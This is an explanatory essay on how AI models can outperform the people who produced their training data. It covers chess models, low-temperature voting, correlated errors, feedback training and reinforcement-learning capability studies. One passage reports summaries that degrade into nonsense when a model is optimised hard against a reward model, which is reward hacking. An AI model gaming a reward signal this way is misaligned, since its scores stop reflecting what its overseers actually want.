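Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks learned from Stockfish, which plays far better than any person. A model that learns only from people can still outperform everyone it learned from. Maia 1, from the same family of programs as Maia-2, learned to predict the moves of players rated between 1100 and 1200, yet it plays at a rating of about 1500, according to Zhang and Malach's blog post about their research, *Transcendence* (2024). Their full paper, *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), uses the word "transcendence" for any case in which a model outperforms everyone who produced its training data.

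### An average cannot beat its best member

Zhang and colleagues call everyone who contributed training data an "expert", however weak. In their basic setting, *k* experts answer the same questions equally often. On question *x*, expert *i* gives answer *y* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). Each answer earns a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and R(*fᵢ*) is the expert's average reward over a test. A model *f̂* achieves transcendence if

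R(*f̂*) > maxᵢ R(*fᵢ*)

The model therefore has to score higher than the best of the experts, which is close to Cunningham's strong standard.

A perfect imitator can never do this at a temperature of one. It reproduces the overall mixture of answers, so *f̂* is the average of the experts' probabilities. Its reward is then the average of their rewards:

R(*f̂*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ R(*fᵢ*) ≤ maxᵢ R(*fᵢ*)

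A model that imitates three experts who score 30, 40 and 50 per cent will score their average, 40 per cent. The average can't exceed the highest score, so the model can at best tie with the top expert, and only if all the experts are equally good.

A lower temperature removes this limit because it raises the share of whichever answer is already the most common. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and experts give the right one 40 per cent of the time and each wrong one 20 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The right answer's share rises to 16/(16 + 4 + 4 + 4), or 57 per cent. In the last column of the table, experts still give the right answer 40 per cent of the time, but 50 per cent of their answers are the same wrong one and the remaining 10 per cent are another.

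| Temperature | Chance of the right answer if the errors are spread evenly | Chance of the right answer if half of all answers share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 25% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The experts are equally accurate in both columns, so the result depends on how their errors are distributed. At temperatures near zero, the model's score on a whole test is the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Zhang and colleagues prove that if this score beats the best expert's, the model also beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature.

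The first column could describe a single careless person. Someone who knows the answer but picks at random 80 per cent of the time will be right 40 per cent of the time and give each wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. A low-temperature model of that person would always be right. Zhang and colleagues also consider specialists. If ten experts are each perfect in one of ten fields and guess among four answers in the others, each scores 32.5 per cent overall. On each question, the one specialist answers correctly and the nine guessers spread their answers evenly, so the right answer is chosen 32.5 per cent of the time and each wrong one 22.5 per cent. A model of the whole group scores 100 per cent at a temperature near zero.

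A combined vote can also be right when every voter's favourite answer is wrong. Zhang and Malach illustrate this with two experts who lean towards different mistakes. For example, both might give the right answer 40 per cent of the time, but the first gives wrong answer A the other 60 per cent of the time and the second gives wrong answer B. In an equal mixture of the two, the right answer is the most common, with 40 per cent against 30 for each wrong one. Either expert alone would always be wrong if they always gave their most frequent answer.

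### A better player made from weak ones

Zhang and Malach compare their chess experiment to a game in an auditorium. Ben has never played chess, but the audience is full of players rated 1000, who each shout a move on his turn. If he always plays the most popular suggestion, he avoids any blunder that most of the audience would avoid. Each spectator blunders several times a game, but rarely at the same moment as the others, so Ben plays better than any of them.

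To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three small language models on the written moves of Lichess games, using only games by players rated below 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The training data did not include the rules, the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced strength levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

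At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. The first was about 450 points above the strongest player it had learned from, so by the Elo formula it should score about 93 points in 100 games against that player. At a temperature of one, neither model beat its cap, as the theory predicts. The third model did not beat its cap at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the first model and compared the moves it played at a temperature of 0.001 with moves it might have played at a temperature of one. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that were Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. We would expect this pattern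 if the model was mostly avoiding occasional blunders.

To explain the third model's failure, the researchers measured how much players disagree. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 0 if everyone plays the same move in a position and 1 if players choose all the legal moves equally often. They calculated it for positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which are mainly openings and endgames. The average fell as the rating cap rose, so stronger players disagreed less and a vote among them could correct fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 who makes slips.

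Three models are too few to confirm this explanation. All three ended up near 1500, which may instead be the best that networks of that size could do. Karvonen's chess model, whose training code Zhang and colleagues reused, also played at about 1450, judging by its win rate against a weakened Stockfish, although the rating scales differ. If size was the limit, a larger network might have surpassed the 1500 cap too.

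These ratings are all far below the human best. The average Lichess player is rated about 1500, so the successful models went from well below average to about average. Carlsen's official rating is about 1,300 points higher, and the two scales don't differ by nearly enough to close that gap. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning. They don't claim that their models found anything a human expert couldn't.

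A model that imitated the world's best players would benefit less from a majority vote. It could avoid the blunders that most grandmasters avoid, which might help it considerably over a long tournament. But it would repeat any misjudgement that most of them share. If Carlsen alone saw the best move in a position, a model that followed the majority would play the move the others preferred.

### Removing errors from text

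Testing for transcendence in language is harder because researchers rarely know how skilled the people who wrote a training text were. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, solved this by inventing both the facts and the experts. They took a network of real facts, replaced the names with fictional ones, and gave each simulated expert a partly wrong version of it. They then turned the experts' knowledge into paragraphs of simple sentences, each linking two names, and trained GPT-2 on these paragraphs. Because the names were fictional, the model could not have learned the facts anywhere else.

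In the first experiment, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and made independent errors on the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. About 20 of the experts know any given fact, while the other 80 spread their answers over many wrong names, so the right answer is usually the most common. This requires many experts, because with only five there is a 33 per cent chance that none of them knows a given fact. At a temperature of one, the model's accuracy was close to a single expert's.

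Experiments with ordinary language models confirm only part of this. Zhang and colleagues tested several on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved their scores. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reports larger gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained to do mathematics. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly in competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

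| Sampling method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of one | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |

These results show that a model's most probable answers are better than its typical ones. They don't show transcendence, because neither team limited the ability of the people who wrote the training text. Those people surely included mathematicians who would have solved nearly all of the competition problems.

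Karan and Du's power sampling, the method in the last row, addresses a problem that arises when answers are longer than a chess move. At a low temperature, a language model favours the most probable next token, which need not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose that one opening word leads to a single answer with a probability of 40 per cent, and another leads to two answers with probabilities of 30 per cent each. The second word has a total probability of 60 per cent, so a model at a temperature near zero chooses it and produces one of the 30 per cent answers. Power sampling repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep changes that make the whole answer more probable, so it would favour the 40 per cent answer.

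Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) question the theory behind power sampling in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They trained models to match the method's target probabilities more faithfully than the sampling procedure does, and found noisy gains that depended on the model and the task. They conclude that power sampling works simply by finding answers to which the base model already gives a high probability.

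Finding such answers helps most when a question has one right answer. Karan and Du tested three models on general requests, such as recommendations and emails, and had another language model judge the responses. A low temperature lowered one model's score from 7.05 to 5.29 but raised the other two models' scores. The most common opening for a film review isn't usually the best one, and voting can't find a better one unless good writers tend to agree.

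### When people share a mistake

For majority voting among people to work, individuals must do better than chance and their errors must not be highly correlated, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026). Social influence makes errors more correlated, and people who write on the internet often copy from one another. A thousand web pages that repeat the same false story about a historical figure may have a single source.

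*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of a large group. If *n* voters' errors have a correlation of γ, their vote is about as steady as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, and adding more makes almost no difference. Correlation of this kind only slows a vote down if every question still has a majority for the right answer. But if a shared misconception leaves most people wrong on 10 per cent of the questions, the majority will get those wrong however many people vote.

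In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training itself filters out such errors. He trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in the other they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution his error generator could have produced. A perfect imitator would give the correct solution half of their combined probability.

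A model with 86 million adjustable values, trained on random errors, gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the time. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8 per cent, or 49.3 per cent when the solutions were equally long, so the model showed no preference for the truth. At a temperature near zero, the model trained on random errors solved 52.8 per cent of test problems, and the one trained on the false rule solved 35.5 per cent. When solutions that followed the false rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the model preferred the wrong solution in 90 per cent of pairs.

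Krestnikov found the same contrast in models with up to 3 billion adjustable values. He also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs in which he made the same replacements throughout, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". These models preferred the original paragraphs no more often than chance. His models are much smaller than commercial ones, about which he makes no claims, and he can't fully explain the results. In one experiment, the models did slightly prefer the truth to a consistent false rule. In an earlier version, he also argued that models favour the truth more strongly when the false rule is longer and more complicated, but he withdrew the claim after further tests.

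The rule that a model can't beat its sources at a temperature of one assumes that it imitates them perfectly. A real model may fail to learn random errors, because they follow no pattern, and so do slightly better than its sources. This gain was at most 9 percentage points in Krestnikov's main experiment, much smaller than the gains from lowering the temperature.

When language models share errors, their majority vote can score below the best single model on a real examination. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the answers of 15 models to multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, the best single model on 90.5 per cent, and at least one model on 98.4 per cent. If we treat the models as a group of experts,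 these three scores correspond roughly to the medium, strong and super-strong standards. A model that imitated the whole group and always gave its most common answer would therefore score about 6 points less than the group's best member.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which analyses the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, also finds that because models share errors, adding more of them to a committee can't reduce its error below a certain level. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that simple averages of people's forecasts often beat a randomly chosen forecaster only modestly, and that famous successes may have given people an exaggerated idea of what human crowds can do.

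### Learning from whoever knows the subject

A model can avoid some shared mistakes if the people who make them seldom write about the subject. Most people have wrong ideas about contract law, for example, but lawyers write most of the text about it. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill selection", and it corresponds to what Cunningham calls "specialisation". It works even at a temperature of one, because in this case the experts don't answer every question equally often.

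Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 10 per cent in the other's. Both score 50 per cent on a test divided equally between the two fields. If each wrote 80 per cent of the text in their own field and the other wrote the rest, a model that perfectly imitates their combined writing scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10, or 74 per cent, and beats them both. If each wrote half the text in their own field, the model scores 50 per cent. If each wrote only 20 per cent, it scores 26 per cent, less than either expert.

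Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can outdo both of two experts at a temperature of one only if, on average over the test, the expert who is better on a question is also more likely to have written about it in the training text. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success. If the lawyer were also slightly better at cryptography, for example, imitating the cryptographer would only lower the model's score.

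The researchers divided the fictional facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each simulated expert correct knowledge of 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. The model's answers were almost perfect when there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects. Its answers got worse as experts wrote more about subjects they didn't know. However, the researchers seem to have chosen each expert's errors separately, and the model answered at a temperature of zero. Some of its success may therefore have come from random errors cancelling out, so the experiment doesn't fully test whether selection can overcome a misconception that most people share.

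Cunningham gives the example of a model trained on children's scans labelled by a paediatric radiologist and animal scans labelled by a veterinary radiologist. The model could outperform either radiologist across the whole collection. He also considers two people who write down answers to every question, including those they know nothing about. He conjectures that a model trained on their answers would learn the average of their beliefs, and would then do worse than each person on the questions that person had studied.

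Developers can also try to identify the reliable people directly. *REALM* (2026) describes a way to train a language model on labels from annotators of unequal skill. Given only the labels and who supplied each one, the model estimates each annotator's reliability as it learns the task. The method treats each label as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess. An annotator who makes the same mistake as everyone else isn't guessing at random, and could still look reliable.

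Selecting writers by subject identifies those who write about hydrology, but it doesn't single out the best hydrologist among them, whose few texts have little influence on training.

### Joining what different people know

Voting and selection can only produce answers that somebody already gives. To answer a question that no individual can, the model has to combine what several people know. Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalisation, and Cunningham calls it interpolation.

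We can illustrate a simple case of Cunningham's mathematical model with a farm. A field yields 10 tonnes with both fertiliser and irrigation. One farmer has seen the yield fall to 6 without fertiliser, and another has seen it fall to 7 without irrigation. Neither has seen a field that lacks both. A language model trained on both farmers' records can subtract the two losses, 4 and 3, from 10 and predict that such a field yields 3 tonnes. The prediction is right only if the two effects add up, as Cunningham assumes. If fertiliser doesn't help a dry field, the true yield without either is 7.

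Abreu and colleagues tested this kind of inference in a language model with questions that combine two facts. A question might ask where a woman's employer is based, when one expert knows which company she works for, another knows where that company is based, and no expert knows both. The model was Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Its training data also included 80,000 combined facts in which both parts fell within one expert's subject, which gave it examples of the form such questions take.

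| Method | Correct answers to questions that no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Simple shortcut, such as naming the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Model answering directly | 34% |
| Same, with more varied wording in the training text | 37% |
| Model writing down the intermediate fact first | Over 60% |

The model had learned the individual facts almost perfectly, but when it had to answer immediately, it combined them correctly in only about a third of cases. Knowing both facts was therefore far from enough. The model did better the more examples that combined facts it had seen in training, but real experts supply only a limited number of these.

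Writing down the intermediate fact made the task much easier. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation into selection, because the model can answer two questions in turn, each of which some expert could have answered. Still, no single expert could have given the final answer. A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore go beyond each of its sources by taking a series of steps, each familiar to at least one of them.

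Outside the laboratory, clear cases are harder to find. In 2023 Cunningham had not found a precise question that a language model could answer accurately but no human could. He suggested translation between two languages when no living person speaks both, but knew of no explicit test. His other examples are weaker. GPT-3 did fairly well in Catalan, although only 0.02 per cent of its training text was in Catalan, so it could presumably state facts in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew. But someone who spoke another language would have known those facts. Cunningham also thought that arguably no person could write a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, but a good poet who had watched the episode surely could.

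### Which mechanisms can pass which standard

Cunningham lists five ways an imitator could outdo people. Three match Abreu and colleagues' categories. The other two are priors, which are the assumptions a learner brings to the data, and tacit knowledge, which people use but can't state. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which seems closest to what Cunningham means by priors.

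| Cunningham's mechanism | Abreu and colleagues' name | What it requires | Highest standard it can beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Denoising | People whose errors differ | Strong |
| Specialisation | Selection | People who write mostly about what they know | Strong |
| Interpolation | Generalisation | Separate pieces of knowledge that fit together | Super-strong |
| Priors | None | Patterns in the data that people have missed | Super-strong |
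| Tacit knowledge | None | People who can recognise better work than they can produce | Super-strong |

The first two mechanisms can take a language model to the strong standard but no further, because a model that picks the most common answer, or the specialist's answer, repeats what somebody already said. It can match the best person on each question but can't beat them. Averaging numerical answers is a partial exception, since opposite errors can cancel, but in a large group somebody's answer will usually be closer to the truth than the average.

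A model that removes noise by giving a group's most common answer does no better than a poll of the same people would. It therefore passes the strong standard only where the poll would beat the group's best member. A poll might do that among players rated 1000, but it did not among the models that took the Colombian law questions.

Interpolation can meet even the super-strong standard, but all four standards compare the model with people who answer separately. The two experts in Abreu and colleagues' experiment could quickly work out where the woman's employer was based if they talked to each other. A model may save people from having to find each other, which could be very valuable when the relevant facts are in two distant fields and nobody suspects a connection. That makes it better than any individual, but not necessarily than a well-organised group.

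Tacit knowledge also comes from people. Many people can tell that one picture is more attractive than another without being able to paint either. A model that has learned to predict their judgements could search through a huge number of pictures for the one they would like best. This goes beyond imitation, since the model no longer produces what people would produce. Developers usually do this by training the model on people's ratings.

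Of the five mechanisms, only priors could supply something that no group of people knew, even collectively. Cunningham's example is a model trained on astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. Since the 1950s, researchers have found that simple statistical formulas can beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few pieces of information, so a machine doesn't need to be sophisticated to find patterns that people miss. But Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model finding such a pattern.

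Even if a model had found such a cycle, the wording of the prompt would determine whether anybody saw it. Cunningham suggests that a model asked where Venus will be on 16 June would answer as an astronomer would, using the accepted theory, including its errors. If the prompt were instead the beginning of an observation record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model would predict what the astronomer would actually see.

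## Does reinforcement learning carry models past the people they learned from?

Training a model to imitate people penalises it for any word they would not have written, even if the word is better than theirs. Current assistants have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards a high-scoring answer whether or not a person would have written it. How far this training can take them depends on where the scores come from.

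### Scores from human ratings

Ratings let a model learn from people's tacit knowledge, such as their ability to recognise better work than they can produce. Cunningham compares this to memory, because people are better at recognising a word they saw earlier than at recalling it.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used ratings to train models to summarise posts from the website Reddit. They first trained a language model to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts. Hired raters then compared pairs of summaries and picked the better one. From these choices the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to give each summary a score such that

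chance that raters prefer summary A to summary B = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 means a 73 per cent chance. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to raise the summarising model's scores, penalising it for moving too far from the original imitator.

Raters preferred the summaries of the larger model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, to the human ones about 70 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a model with 1.3 billion parameters 61 per cent of the time, but those of a model about ten times that size, trained only to imitate human summaries, just 43 per cent of the time. Training on ratings therefore took the first two models past the typical writer they had learned from.

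That writer set a low bar. Cunningham doubted that the human writers were attempting the same task as the model, and they probably weren't. They were summarizing their own posts for other Reddit users, while the raters judged how well a summary conveyed the post to somebody who hadn't read it. The raters gave full marks to only 23 per cent of the human summaries, compared with 45 per cent of the larger model's. They also preferred longer summaries, and correcting for length reduces the model's 70 per cent to 65. OpenAI's own paper, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, says the models "have likely not reached human-level performance", because people could write better summaries than the Reddit users did.

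In the same account, the best summaries the researchers got from this training scored at about the 99th percentile of the human ones, as measured by the reward model. If we trust the reward model, about one human summary in a hundred was at least as good.

A reward model can be trusted only so far. When the researchers trained models harder and harder against an early reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. One of the later ones began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". By that stage, people tended to give lower ratings to the summaries that the reward model scored higher.

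The raters' judgement is another limit. In an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters also preferred a model's summaries to human ones, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Some raters may have relied on copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A model can learn to write better than its raters, but if they can't tell a correct proof from a plausible wrong one, it can't learn the difference from their ratings.

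### Scores from an automatic check

An automatic checker can compare a final answer with the known one, run code against tests, or verify a formal proof. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives such checks as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of training the dominant form of post-training for large reasoning models.

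An automatic checker needs no human example of a good solution, and it can accept a proof that no person would have found. But this works only for tasks where someone can build a reliable checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) notes that such checkers usually give no credit for partly correct answers, even nearly perfect ones.

The model also has to succeed sometimes before it can learn. In the most common method, it attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

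advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.65 and the others get −0.38, so training makes the correct solution more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most often with the hardest problems, where the model most needs new ways of reasoning. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would find a correct solution in only about one in every 1,250 groups of eight.

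### The argument for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating humans can make a system competent at many things but "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". They think developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Human data also doesn't contain theorems or technologies that no one has discovered yet. Silver and Sutton want systems to learn mainly from their own actions and the results, because this data improves as the system does.

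Go is the best historical case for their view. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned from no human games. It began with random moves, trained only by playing itself, and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

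For mathematics, Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Imitation can do somewhat more than their argument might suggest. Sampling at a low temperature can remove random errors, and Abreu and colleagues' model combined facts that no single expert knew. But in both cases the group already had the necessary knowledge, so these results don't answer the point about new theorems.

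Learning from experience is also usually harder than it is in Go. When a program plays against itself, it always has a winning side to learn from, even if both sides play terribly, and the rules automatically determine who won. A language model that fails every attempt at a hard problem has no successful attempt to learn from, and most subjects have no rules that determine which answer is best. Even AlphaProof, which had a perfect checker, started from human proofs.

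### One success in many tries

A higher score after reinforcement learning could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves more reliably what it could already solve occasionally. To separate the two, researchers use pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

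If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem in one try (*p* = 0.02), it has an 18 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries and an 87 per cent chance in 100. A model that almost always fails on a single try may therefore solve most problems given enough tries.

Suppose a base model solves problems A and B 2 per cent of the time each. Training raises its success rate on A to 90 per cent but eliminates the approach that occasionally solved B.

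| Model | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average, one try | Average, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 2% | 2% | 87% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on one try and much worse on 100.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On six sets of mathematics problems, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In a separate experiment, training raised success on one try from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent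 on the training problems, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

With enough tries, a model might get the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model did for 23 of its 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

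They also tested distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many tries they were given. In these experiments, imitation added new abilities while reinforcement learning mostly didn't, which is almost the opposite of what Silver and Sutton's argument would suggest. But distillation needs a stronger teacher, and DeepSeek-R1 had become strong at reasoning largely through reinforcement learning.

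### Problems the base model could not solve

Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can add abilities, especially when training runs longer. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites an earlier project, ProRL, which reported that prolonged training let a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

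For their own test, they built a puzzle in which a model shortens strings of letters by fixed rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They trained a small model from scratch on single steps, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. The harder puzzles needed more single steps than fit in the model's 256-token limit.

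On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 puzzles in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such puzzles within 16 tries, although it had trained only on the three easier levels. It had learned to combine steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". These combined steps began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training, so a shorter experiment would have missed them. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, when they trained it to simplify logic circuits.

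In one comparison with reinforcement learning, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts worked faster at first but soon stopped helping, because the model also learned invalid steps from solutions that were right by luck. Reinforcement learning used the failed attempts too, so it discouraged steps that appeared more often in them than in successful ones.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce methods that the base model almost never uses. However, the base model could already do each step on its own, and it may have failed on the hardest puzzles only because it ran out of space.

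*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it had never solved in any of its sampled attempts. The researchers first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, which gave it something to learn from before its first full solution. They then rewarded it only for passing all the tests. After a long period with almost no complete successes, the model suddenly found the key strategy, and its success rate rose by nearly 100 percentage points.

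The evidence from less artificial tasks is more limited. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model trained to carry out research tasks did better in two tries than its base model did in 16. But the base model might have caught up with more tries, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a modified method solved three problems from a mathematics competition that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained version solved. The base model also assigned low probability to the successful solutions, but three problems is a very small sample.

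### The dispute in 2026

The studies may disagree largely because they tested different kinds of problem. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved results when models had 128 tries at a problem, but only if the original training text covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. That would explain why studies of competition mathematics, which is common in training text, found little new ability, while studies of unfamiliar puzzles found a lot.

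The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained base model improved its results both when it had one try and when it had 32. When the model had first learned from worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made it more likely to give answers it could already find.

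For the usual training methods, results from late 2026 mostly support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a model, always giving its most probable output, got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published reasoning models with the models they started from. Much of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more often on problems the starting model could already solve. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5 per cent of these wins held up.

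Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, so Yang's method should, if anything, overstate how common new abilities are. But his starting models had already learned from stronger models' solutions, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

Some developers already act on such findings. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with this training, describes a test that gave each model 64 tries at each of 30 problems. The base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer training run it had planned. The report calls the result decisive for the team's own system but leaves open whether another method, such as ProRL's, would have done better.

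Cai and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a procedure that adds a little help from a stronger model. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Three rounds of the other procedure, each starting with the stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of the trained model's ability, raised it by 9.8 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed a problem 256 times, 226 became solvable, but 38 that had been solvable no longer were. Because the method needs worked solutions, it cannot start from problems that no person or model has solved.

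Most of these studies use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not apply to much longer training of the largest commercial models.

### Rare answers and new ones

There is no sharp line between a rare answer and an impossible one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. But if a model would write a particular proof once in a billion tries, a user who asks a thousand times has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it. If training raises the chance per try to one in ten, the model has in practice gained a new ability.

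Training can also take a model past the best person by making rare correct answers reliable. Suppose the best person solves 80 problems in a set of 100, and a base model can solve 95 of them, but each only 2 per cent of the time. With one try per problem, the model solves about two. If training raises its success rate on those 95 problems to 90 per cent, it will solve 85 or 86. It has not learned to solve any new problems, but it meets Cunningham's strong standard because it beats the best person over the whole set.

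With 100 tries at each problem, the base model would also beat that person, solving about 82. But someone would have to pick out the correct answers, which is easy if a program can check them and very hard if the question is whether a legal argument would persuade a judge. When answers are hard to check, users mostly depend on the first one they get, so reliability matters even more. Yet training on these questions has to rely on human ratings.

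The super-strong standard requires a model to do better than the best person on each question, which takes more than reliability. A model that solves an open mathematical problem meets the standard on that question, because nobody had solved it before. Reinforcement learning could produce such a solution by making a very rare idea more common, or by building up methods in stages, as in the letter puzzles, where each success makes a harder one more likely. An automatic check can keep rewarding the model beyond human level, but to keep improving, the model still needs partial credit or problems it can occasionally solve.

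## Is writing an expert-level conversation a superhuman feat?

No automatic checker can grade an expert-level conversation, so the claim that a model converses like an expert depends on human judges. Suppose someone asks a language model for a dialogue in which two mathematicians discuss why some infinite sets are larger than others, and it writes two pages in twenty seconds, without a draft or a correction. A specialist compares the dialogue with the transcript of a real conversation on the same subject and thinks the two are equally good.

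### The text and the writing of it

Nothing in those two pages is superhuman. Two mathematicians could have said every line, and two others have said something just as good. Cunningham's verbal definition of "superhuman" requires an answer better than any human can give, and matching two experts does not meet that definition.

The model wrote the two pages in twenty seconds, in which time the fastest typist would have finished a sentence or two. It also wrote both parts, and it could go straight on to a dialogue between two tax lawyers. The model only ties with people at writing a good dialogue, but no one has ever been able to write one in twenty seconds. Cunningham's four standards don't mention time, so whether the same two pages count as superhuman under them depends on whether the time limit is part of the task.

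Whether writing an expert-level conversation is a superhuman feat should depend on the conversation's purpose, which determines whether speed matters. Readers of a textbook don't care how long a chapter took to write, but a student who wants to question the two mathematicians can't wait three days for each reply. Chess has separate championships for fast games, and winning one doesn't make a player the best in the world at slow chess.

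### Writing without going back

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that a person can spend an hour writing a rap battle, while training rewards a model for predicting it on the fly. The model does a fixed number of calculation steps for each token, roughly 200 for GPT-4 by Yudkowsky's estimate, and can't change the token afterward. If a mathematician in the conversation says a proof has three steps and it turns out to need four, a human author can change the word "three", but a model that answers immediately has to make a character admit the mistake.

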